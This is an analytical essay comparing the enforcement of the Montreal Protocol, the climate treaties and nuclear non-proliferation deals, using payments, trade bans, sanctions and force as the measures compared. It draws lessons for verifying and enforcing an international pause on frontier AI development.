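Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile campaigned against regulation. In 1980 it helped set up an industry group to resist a wider American ban, and soon afterwards stopped funding its research on substitutes.

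In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont supported a worldwide limit on CFC emissions and said substitutes could be on sale in about five years if companies had a reason to develop them. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman still refused to halt production. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel found ozone losses over populated areas, the company called for a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

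DuPont officials said the science had changed their minds, and that nobody had discussed money in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think the company had already decided in 1986, partly for commercial reasons. CFCs had become a poor business because an American ban on most aerosol uses had left factories with excess capacity and no power to raise prices. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them, but nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap. DuPont also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first, and preferred a treaty that also bound its European competitors.

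European competitors such as ICI feared that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes, and at first they accepted a limit only if it left room for production to grow. They later changed their position because they could make substitutes too. Smith (1998) describes DuPont lobbying between 1986 and 1988 for a binding agreement and then for a stronger one, and compares its earlier resistance with that of oil companies over climate change in the 1990s.

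The new business was smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, which had bought DuPont's most profitable CFC, switched to washing circuit boards with water-based solutions or found ways to avoid washing them. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had planned to sell during the transition.

### The trade ban and the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Parties also banned imports from non-parties of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs that did not contain them, such as circuit boards, but the parties decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A non-party could escape the penalties by showing that it met the same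 limits as the parties.

The trade ban was credible because it also protected the countries imposing it. Without it, production could have moved to non-parties, and companies in member countries would have lost sales to competitors there. South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (Brack, 1996) lists the trade ban among the country's reasons for joining.

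China and India were harder to persuade. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, and the two governments saw no reason to give up cheap refrigerators to solve a problem that others had caused. The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no guaranteed funding. In London in June 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

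The fund pays the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but not the profit the owner might have made by continuing as before. Developing countries hold half the seats on its governing committee. The London amendments also recognise that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money, so they can cite a lack of funding if others complain that they haven't complied.

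In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out CFC production. It paid them in yearly instalments after auditors had checked each country's output, and a country that missed a target would have lost some of the money. China stopped ordinary production in 2007 and India in 2008, both before the 2010 deadline.

Donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, and the fund approved $4.49 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries and reports phasing out about 510,000 tonnes of chemical production and consumption, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. The approved money works out at about $8,800 a tonne, although some of it now goes to cutting greenhouse gases that do not harm ozone. In 2023 donors agreed on a record $1 billion for the next three years,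 according to Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund*. They were due to negotiate the following round in November 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026).

World CFC production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009.

### Substitutes, payments and penalties compared

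The low cost of switching to substitutes best explains why rich countries gave up CFCs. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so even a substitute costing several times as much hardly affected buyers. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain $1,373 billion, or 65 times the cost. FAO concludes that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have achieved separately.

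That conclusion is too strong. On the same figures, the United States would have secured only 38% of its benefit by acting alone, and the rest depended on other countries. Use of CFCs was growing fast in developing countries, where governments had less money for new factories. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement "only a partial" solution and credits later developments with transforming it. The most important of these included the London amendments of 1990, which replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out and set up the fund.

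The fund probably made the most difference in China and India, which had refused to join the treaty before donors offered money and joined soon after. The United States stood to gain about $2.2 trillion from other countries' cuts, hundreds of times what all the donors together have paid into the fund.

The effect of the trade ban is harder to judge, because a threat that works is seldom carried out. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett counts the Montreal Protocol among the few treaties that changed what states do, and he gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for removing the temptation to free ride. Substitutes alone would not have removed it, since a non-party could have kept selling cheaper CFCs to everyone. But the ban also depended on the substitutes, because governments would have been reluctant to cut off trade in refrigerators if nobody knew how to make one without CFCs.

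Russia needed both payments and penalties. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not meet the deadline for industrialised countries. They restricted its exports of CFCs, and the Global Environment Facility and other donors helped pay for the transition. Russian factories stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

Some cheating did occur. Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions of one of the main CFCs had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, when production should have been close to zero. A year later Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The treaty survived, and the delay in the ozone layer's recovery was probably small, but the violations had continued for about six years before scientists exposed them.

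### Paying companies to destroy HFC-23

Paying companies to cut emissions of HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, went badly wrong. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they cut, and could sell the credits to buyers in rich countries. HFC-23 warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The rules counted one tonne of it as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a company earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it burned.

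A factory whose waste gas amounted to 3% of its output therefore earned about 350 credits for each tonne of refrigerant it made, worth €3,500 at €10 a credit. Michael Wara, in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million in total, and that buyers would pay about €4.7 billion for the credits. The buyers could have achieved the same result for about 2% of that money by paying for the equipment, as the Multilateral Fund does.

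The scheme's administrators had seen this danger, so they admitted only existing factories and capped the credits according to past production and waste. But in a 2011 study of these projects, Lambert Schneider found that some factories produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits and more when they could. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian plants in a related scheme had raised their waste to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, so companies were being rewarded under one treaty for making a chemical that another was meant to eliminate.

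The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Producers then had little reason to keep burning the gas unless their governments made them. China and India announced programmes to destroy it, and official reports implied a steep fall in emissions. But Stanley and colleagues (2020) estimated from air samples that world emissions in 2018 were the highest on record.

A pause that paid developers for each large training run they cancelled would invite the same abuse, because a developer could plan runs just to cancel them. Paying for inspection equipment or for converting a chip factory would be safer because an auditor can check those costs.

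### The lobby against Kyoto

American oil, coal, car and electricity companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. It opposed compulsory limits on greenhouse gases and publicly questioned the science. In 1995 its own scientific advisers wrote that the basis for the greenhouse effect was well established and "cannot be denied", according to documents that *The New York Times* reported on in 2009.

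In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits, the coalition and its allies backed a $13 million advertising campaign. It criticized the treaty for not binding developing countries and used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." That July the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. According to a State Department briefing note for a meeting with the coalition that year, Bush rejected the protocol partly because of the coalition's input.

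However, officials preparing to meet a lobby group have reason to flatter it, and trade unions also opposed the treaty. Senators might have worried about exempting China even without the coalition's advertisements. The coalition's complaint was effective because it was partly true. Restricting American factories but not Chinese ones could have moved some production to China, and the Kyoto Protocol, unlike the Montreal Protocol, had no trade ban to prevent this. President Trump's objection to an American slowdown in AI is much the same.

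DuPont could sell its customers another product in place of the one it lost, but the coalition's members could not. A coal company, for example, had nothing else to sell. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly wrote, in the year of the Kyoto conference, that the costs of preventing climate change would fall on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely. BP, Shell and Ford had left the coalition by the end of 1999, and it closed in 2002, after the United States had rejected the Kyoto treaty.

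### Weak penalties in the Kyoto and Paris agreements

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below 1990 levels on average. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. This penalty was weak because the country could negotiate an easier target for the next period or refuse to accept one.

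A country could also leave the Kyoto Protocol. Canada had promised to reduce its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose well above that level. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. It paid no penalty, and its environment minister said that leaving had saved about C$14 billion. Japan and Russia stayed in but took no targets for the second commitment period.

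The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped penalties. Each country sets its own target, and the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-punitive". Nearly every state joined, which was much easier because joining required so little. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Barrett concludes that Kyoto achieved tiny cuts in emissions. He also notes that the Montreal Protocol has achieved five to six times as much, because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases.

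### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tested a stronger penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, which each country can impose through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

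He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated whether each would do better inside the club or outside, given what the others did. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no club survived, and every region went back to doing the little that was in its own interest. At a carbon price of $25, all 15 regions joined with a tariff of only a few per cent. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to work well, and at $100, most regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

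The club fails at high prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the carbon price, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. In the model, small tariffs slightly benefit the countries that impose them, because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers. Members therefore have a reason to carry out their threat to penalize outsiders.

Nordhaus mostly assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he accepts that governments would have to change international trade law to allow the tariffs. China's 2025 export licences for rare earths suggest that a large economy would retaliate. Nobody has tried his club. The European Union began charging some importers for the carbon in goods such as steel and cement in 2026, but the charge mainly removes a cost advantage and is much weaker than a tariff on everything a country exports.

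### How closely AI resembles these cases

| | Fur seals | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to stop, or would have to | Canadian and Japanese crews | A few large chemical companies, then many smaller ones | A few developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| What they could do instead | Take a share of the skins from land | Sell substitutes at higher prices | Sell the models they already have |
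| What others can check | Ships and marked skins | Factory output and air samples | Chips and large data centres |
| What a cheat gains | Some skins | Cheap refrigerant | Possibly a lasting strategic lead |
| How long the others have to respond | Years | Years | Perhaps months |

The similarities are greatest in production and trade. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and even fewer control the most advanced steps in making AI chips. Officials could give each chip a registered identity, much as they marked sealskins, and members could refuse to supply or serve any data centre using unregistered chips. MIRI's proposed trade restrictions on non-parties closely resemble the Montreal ban. Like that ban, they would protect members' own companies, which makes them more credible than general sanctions. But the Montreal ban worked because outsiders needed the members' markets,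 and a similar ban would put far less pressure on the United States or China if either stayed out.

A tariff like Nordhaus's would not be enough to make a state pause if it expected to win a race. Suppose a country sells 20% of its output to club members and they impose a 10% tariff. Even if its exporters bear the whole cost and sell as much as before, the country loses only the equivalent of 2% of its output. That loss could outweigh the cost of a modest carbon price, but not the control over its rivals that a government might expect from superintelligence. Nordhaus's club breaks down when the carbon price reaches $100 a tonne, and the leading states could have to give up much more than that under a pause.

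Payments have the same problem of scale. The Multilateral Fund could cover the cost of giving up CFCs because that cost was small. All pledges to the fund from 1991 to 2025 come to less than 1% of what the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026. A similar fund could pay for inspections and chip registers in states with no frontier developer, and persuade many of them to join, but it could not compensate the leading developers for giving up the profits they expect.

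Detection would also have to be much faster under an AI pause than it was for CFCs. Six years of illegal CFC production did limited damage, but in that time a secret AI project could overtake every rival or lose control of what it had built. Air samples can reveal CFCs wherever someone releases them, while a training run leaves no such trace.

AI has no ready substitute of the kind CFCs had. Developers could go on selling existing models and specialised systems, but these would not satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military advantage. Companies are easier to satisfy than governments. A developer that expected to lead the market for certified safe models might support strict rules on all other models, as DuPont did with CFCs. Plan A leaves much more room for such a market than the MIRI ceiling does, because it lets AI keep improving slowly.

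Barrett's account of how the Montreal Protocol worked begins with permanent limits. Chemical companies invested hundreds of millions of dollars in substitutes because they knew the limits on CFCs would not be lifted. A pause is meant to end, so an AI developer could use it to design the next model and buy chips for when the limits lifted. To get companies to put that money into safety instead, governments would have to make the end of the pause depend on safety results rather than a date.

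## Nuclear weapons: aid, guarantees, sanctions and force

Agreements on nuclear weapons require governments to give up something they think their survival depends on, which environmental treaties rarely do. Nuclear agreements are therefore a harder test of whether payments and threats can make a state hold back. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although many more could build them.

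### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. These five must not help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that their nuclear material stays in civil use.

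In return, Article IV recognises these members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits countries that have the technology to share it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear powers in the treaty still have nuclear weapons, which many other members consider unfair. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

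Offering a state civil nuclear technology gives it some of what it would need for a bomb. But Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons, or to get them once they tried. He suggests that foreign purchases, visible reactors and inspections make a secret weapons project easier to detect. A state with reactors to fuel also has more to lose from sanctions. Other researchers have found that civil cooperation agreements do make weapons programmes more likely, so the question isn't settled.

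A coalition that shared compute could hope for the same effects, since a state that relied on monitored foreign chips would be easier to watch and punish. But sharing chips that can also train models is riskier than sharing power reactors, because an ordinary reactor can't produce a bomb without a separate plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and suppliers have tried to keep such plants scarce.

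The United States and the Soviet Union promoted the NPT together in the middle of the Cold War. Andrew Coe explains why the two rivals cooperated in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's book on American policy, *Stopping the Bomb*. If the United States had let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies have them too. Neither would have gained much on the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies. The United States and China might reason the same way about AI in other countries. However, the Cold War rivals were protecting an advantage they both already had, whereas a pause would require both leading AI powers to give one up.

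### Threats to South Korea and Taiwan

In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea, roughly a third of those stationed there. President Park Chung Hee feared that the rest would follow and leave South Korea to face the North alone, so he began a secret nuclear weapons programme. By 1975 his government had agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The NPT permits such plants, but US officials doubted that inspectors could prevent South Korea from using the plutonium in a bomb.

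American officials threatened South Korea with the loss of US Export-Import Bank loans for its civil reactors and with damage to its security relationship with the United States. Park could not easily replace either. Washington also got Canada to hold up the sale of a reactor. South Korea cancelled the French order in early 1976.

Park was vulnerable because a bomb was still years away, and losing American protection in the meantime would have left South Korea more exposed. But carrying out the threat would have given him a better reason to build a bomb. When President Carter planned in 1977 to withdraw American ground troops for unrelated reasons, South Korean officials hinted that they might reconsider nuclear weapons. Carter dropped the plan in 1979. What remained of the weapons programme ended in the early 1980s under Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, who had seized power and wanted American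 support.

Taiwan began its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States sold it arms and enriched uranium for the reactors that produced roughly half its electricity by the mid-1980s. Under American pressure it promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but about ten years later it secretly began building equipment to do so. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, was informing the CIA. He left for the United States in January 1988, and Washington then made Taiwan dismantle the equipment and shut down its main research reactor.

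Hersman and Peters argue in *Nuclear U-Turns* that Taiwan mainly lost the capability to build a bomb, while South Korea mainly changed its intentions. That may be why Taiwan tried again, and why its second attempt ended only after an informer revealed it. A coalition enforcing an AI pause on a state that still wanted superintelligence would similarly have to keep monitoring it after it gave up its chips, and would need informers inside its laboratories.

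### Miller's evidence on sanctions

South Korea and Taiwan were unusual in stopping programmes already under way. Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States imposed sanctions on an existing nuclear weapons programme, and the sanctions succeeded in only three. The failures included South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea from 2002.

Those figures leave out governments that never started a programme because they expected sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for such cases using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. The threat of American sanctions became much more believable in the late 1970s, because Congress had passed laws cutting off aid to states that took certain steps towards a bomb. If the threat deterred anyone, it should have deterred states that relied heavily on American trade, aid or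 troops. Miller found that since then only inward-looking states that depended little on the United States in these ways had sought nuclear weapons. According to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did after that.

A successful threat of sanctions can look like a failure. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Twelve depend on the United States and abandon the idea once Congress passes its sanctions laws. The other eight go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and one gives up. Anyone who counted only the sanctions imposed would report one success in eight, but the policy would have stopped 13 of the 20.

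Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if they surprise the government. South Korea and Taiwan had started theirs before the American laws, when they had little reason to expect punishment. A government can also expect sanctions but underestimate them, for instance by preparing for American measures and then facing sanctions from a much wider group of countries. Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University says in the roundtable that Miller's analysis of such underestimates helps explain why Iraq backed down, and why Iran did for a time.

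Reviewers in the roundtable mostly accept this argument, but they question how much of the decline sanctions alone explain. Julia Macdonald notes that countries exporting nuclear technology began coordinating their controls at about the same time. Fuhrmann suggests that the NPT itself may have made sanctions easier to justify. Miller controlled for whether each country had joined the treaty, but that can't capture any effect the treaty had on non-members. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* is more sceptical. Cleary reviewed American efforts in South Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Brazil in the 1970s and concluded that optimism about stopping fuel-making plants was "misplaced". But he was judging whether Washington could prevent states from making nuclear fuel, which is harder than preventing them from building a bomb.

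The threat of sanctions also depends on Washington's other priorities. The United States largely set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. According to *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023), the United States has not had to sanction a partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. Allies therefore have no recent example to judge the threat by.

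Miller thinks inducements work less well than sanctions. Coe disagrees because a payment for stopping and a penalty for continuing should change a government's calculation in the same way. He argues that American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get the benefits whether or not they stopped their weapons programs. Unconditional payments have the same problem in Gan's model, so these failures are not evidence against conditional payments.

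### What Ukraine received

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine could not fire the weapons, though it might eventually have gained control of them.

In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in exchange for fuel for its power reactors. The United States promised at least $175 million towards dismantling the missiles and their bases. The exchange went in stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium. The last warhead left Ukraine in June 1996.

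Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. American officials had insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because a guarantee might have committed them to fight. If somebody attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, or threatened to, the three would seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but in other cases they only had to consult.

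Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and did not attend the consultations that Ukraine requested. It invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and European countries sent Ukraine large quantities of arms, though the memorandum did not require them to. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* warns that the attack could persuade other states that they need nuclear weapons for their security. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, agrees that the war increases the risk, but points out that governments have managed several of the same dangers before without many new states getting the bomb.

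It is hard to say whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion. Ukraine would have had to take control of them against Russian and American opposition and then pay to maintain them during an economic collapse. The exchange of warheads for fuel was completed, and either side could have stopped it if the other fell behind. The security assurances failed, and by the time Ukraine needed them it had nothing left to withhold. A state that gave up its AI programme for a promise of protection would be in the same position unless it kept some ability to restart the programme.

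### The freeze in North Korea

In October 1994 the United States signed the Agreed Framework with North Korea, which had been close to extracting enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea agreed to freeze its working reactor and plutonium plant, stop building two larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium would build it two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The United States would also ease sanctions and move towards normal relations.

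The freeze held for eight years, but the benefits came late. Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress a few weeks after it was signed, and disputes over money held up the oil. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. By then North Korea had secretly begun working on uranium enrichment, a different route to a bomb. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller says that this violated the spirit of the deal but that Washington had already failed to keep its side.

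American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions from 2006 to 2017. Ford finds in the *Fletcher Forum* that governments did almost nothing to deter other states from leaving the treaty. President Trump's later meetings with Kim Jong-un "collapsed in failure", according to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021).

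The Agreed Framework still had some value, because North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough plutonium for 30 or more bombs a year. But each party lost confidence as the other fell behind on its commitments, and neither the inspections nor the payments were designed to address uranium enrichment. A pause that limited only compute would leave a similar gap for secret work on algorithms.

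### Libya and Iran

Muammar Gaddafi announced in December 2003 that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Years of sanctions had isolated the country, the United States had just invaded Iraq, and in October American and allied officials had intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. These pressures acted at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Gaddafi also gave up rather little, since Libya had bought much of the equipment but was far from making it work.

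In return for agreeing to disarm in 2003, Libya received relief from sanctions and informal assurances about its security. In 2011 the United States backed a NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and they killed him that October. NATO was responding to his attacks on civilians and had not planned the campaign when Libya agreed to disarm. But another government considering the same bargain would care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about why. North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easy to invade.

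Iran's deal of July 2015 was much more detailed. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power reactors, and to keep only a small stock. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted close monitoring. The United States, the European Union and the UN lifted many of their sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other parties could bring back the UN sanctions without facing a Russian or Chinese veto. American officials estimated that Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough material for one bomb before the deal, and at least a year under its limits.

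These terms dealt with Iranian cheating but could not stop the United States from leaving. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, even though the evidence showed Iran was complying, as CNAS notes. Iran kept within the limits for about another year, then gradually exceeded them. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% used in weapons.

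| | Limit in the 2015 deal | Before the strikes of June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% | Unknown |
| Enriched uranium | About 203 kg | 440.9 kg at 60%, and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels | Location and condition unknown |
| Inspections | Continuous monitoring of key sites | Near-daily | None at the bombed sites |

Miller argues from the cases of Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran that Washington has repeatedly punished states that had limited their programmes, which gives other governments less reason to think that complying will spare them from sanctions. He suggests putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, making sanctions relief quick enough for the other country to feel, and giving Congress a chance to vote down a deal before it takes effect, so that more of its members accept the result. Congress did review the Iran deal, and opponents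 failed to block it, but the next president still left.

### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Supporters say the strike kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that the strike pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years after the strike, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

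Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and the investment from $400 million to $10 billion. Hamza is a doubtful witness because he also made claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war that proved wrong, but other evidence confirms that the programme grew and continued in secret. Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed the rest. Other inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 war.

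Bombing doesn't always have this result. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. But Syria had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later, so it had less chance than Iraq to start again.

Iran already had the knowledge and the material when Israel attacked it in June 2025. The United States joined the 12-day war and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, the main enrichment and uranium-processing sites. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then let inspectors into some undamaged sites. It refused to give them access to the bombed sites or to report on its near-weapons-grade uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). European powers restored the UN sanctions. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that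 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Heavy fighting ended in April, but negotiations on limiting the nuclear programme never really began (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister again ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

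The strikes may have delayed Iran a good deal. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities since June 2025. But the agency can't rule out work elsewhere, and the missing uranium, enriched to 60%, would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never inspected.

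Force has also damaged inspections. As The Business Times points out, both attacks on Iran followed findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using inspectors' authority as cover. In November, Iran objected to an American offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying this could turn inspectors into spies. Whether or not the accusations are fair, a government that expects inspection reports to help its attackers has good reason to keep inspectors out. A pause agreement that combined inspections with a threat of military force, as MIRI's draft does, would give suspicious members the same reason.

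### When the enforcers have to stop

Most of the nuclear evidence concerns a powerful state restraining a weaker one. In an AI pause, the United States and China would have to restrain themselves and each other. Neither depends on the other for its defence, as South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States, and both began frontier development long ago. Miller's findings imply that threats of sanctions are least likely to work against such states. No stronger state could make them limit themselves, but each could still agree to limits in return for equal limits on the other, as the Cold War superpowers did in their arms treaties.

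Miller's results are more encouraging about states without a frontier developer. Many of them depend on the United States or China for chips, cloud services, trade or protection. A coalition would probably do best to set penalties in law before these states invest in large projects, much as Congress did with nuclear aid in the 1970s. The United Arab Emirates is less certain because its Institute of Foundation Models already claims to be close behind the leaders. But its government also depends on American chips, and it might respond as South Korea did if it had not expected penalties.

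A coalition that discovered a secret frontier AI project would probably also have less time to act than diplomats had with nuclear programs. Sanctions on Iran took years to produce the 2015 deal, and North Korea's freeze delayed the problem for eight years.

The United States' poor record of keeping its promises would also make bargaining with China harder. Bell (2023) attributes much of the past success of American policy to a domestic consensus that made the country's commitments believable over many years. If Chinese leaders expected the next president to abandon a pause, as Trump abandoned the Iran deal, they would want early benefits and a programme they could restart quickly. The United States would want the same protection against China. The faster both could restart, the less time either would have to respond to a breakout by the other.

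### MIRI's comparison with defensive coalitions

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives a different answer to why rival powers would accept such a demanding agreement. It argues that nonproliferation, which tries to keep an existing weapon out of the wrong hands, is a poor model for its proposal. MIRI wants to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, and to stop the research leading to it. A secret project would then have to do years of forbidden research before it could attempt the final training run. If the leaders kept advancing instead, their discoveries would make it easier for others to follow.

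MIRI thinks the better comparison is a defensive military coalition, in which rivals unite against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq. If American and Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence could destroy them both, their rivalry would matter less.

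This also changes how much a government might be willing to spend. MIRI notes that at its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, and it expects stopping superintelligence to be far cheaper. It thinks deterrence alone would fail because some powerful people would pursue superintelligence, whatever the risk, for the wealth and power it seems to offer. Members would therefore have to control the chips and laboratories so that nobody could build it.

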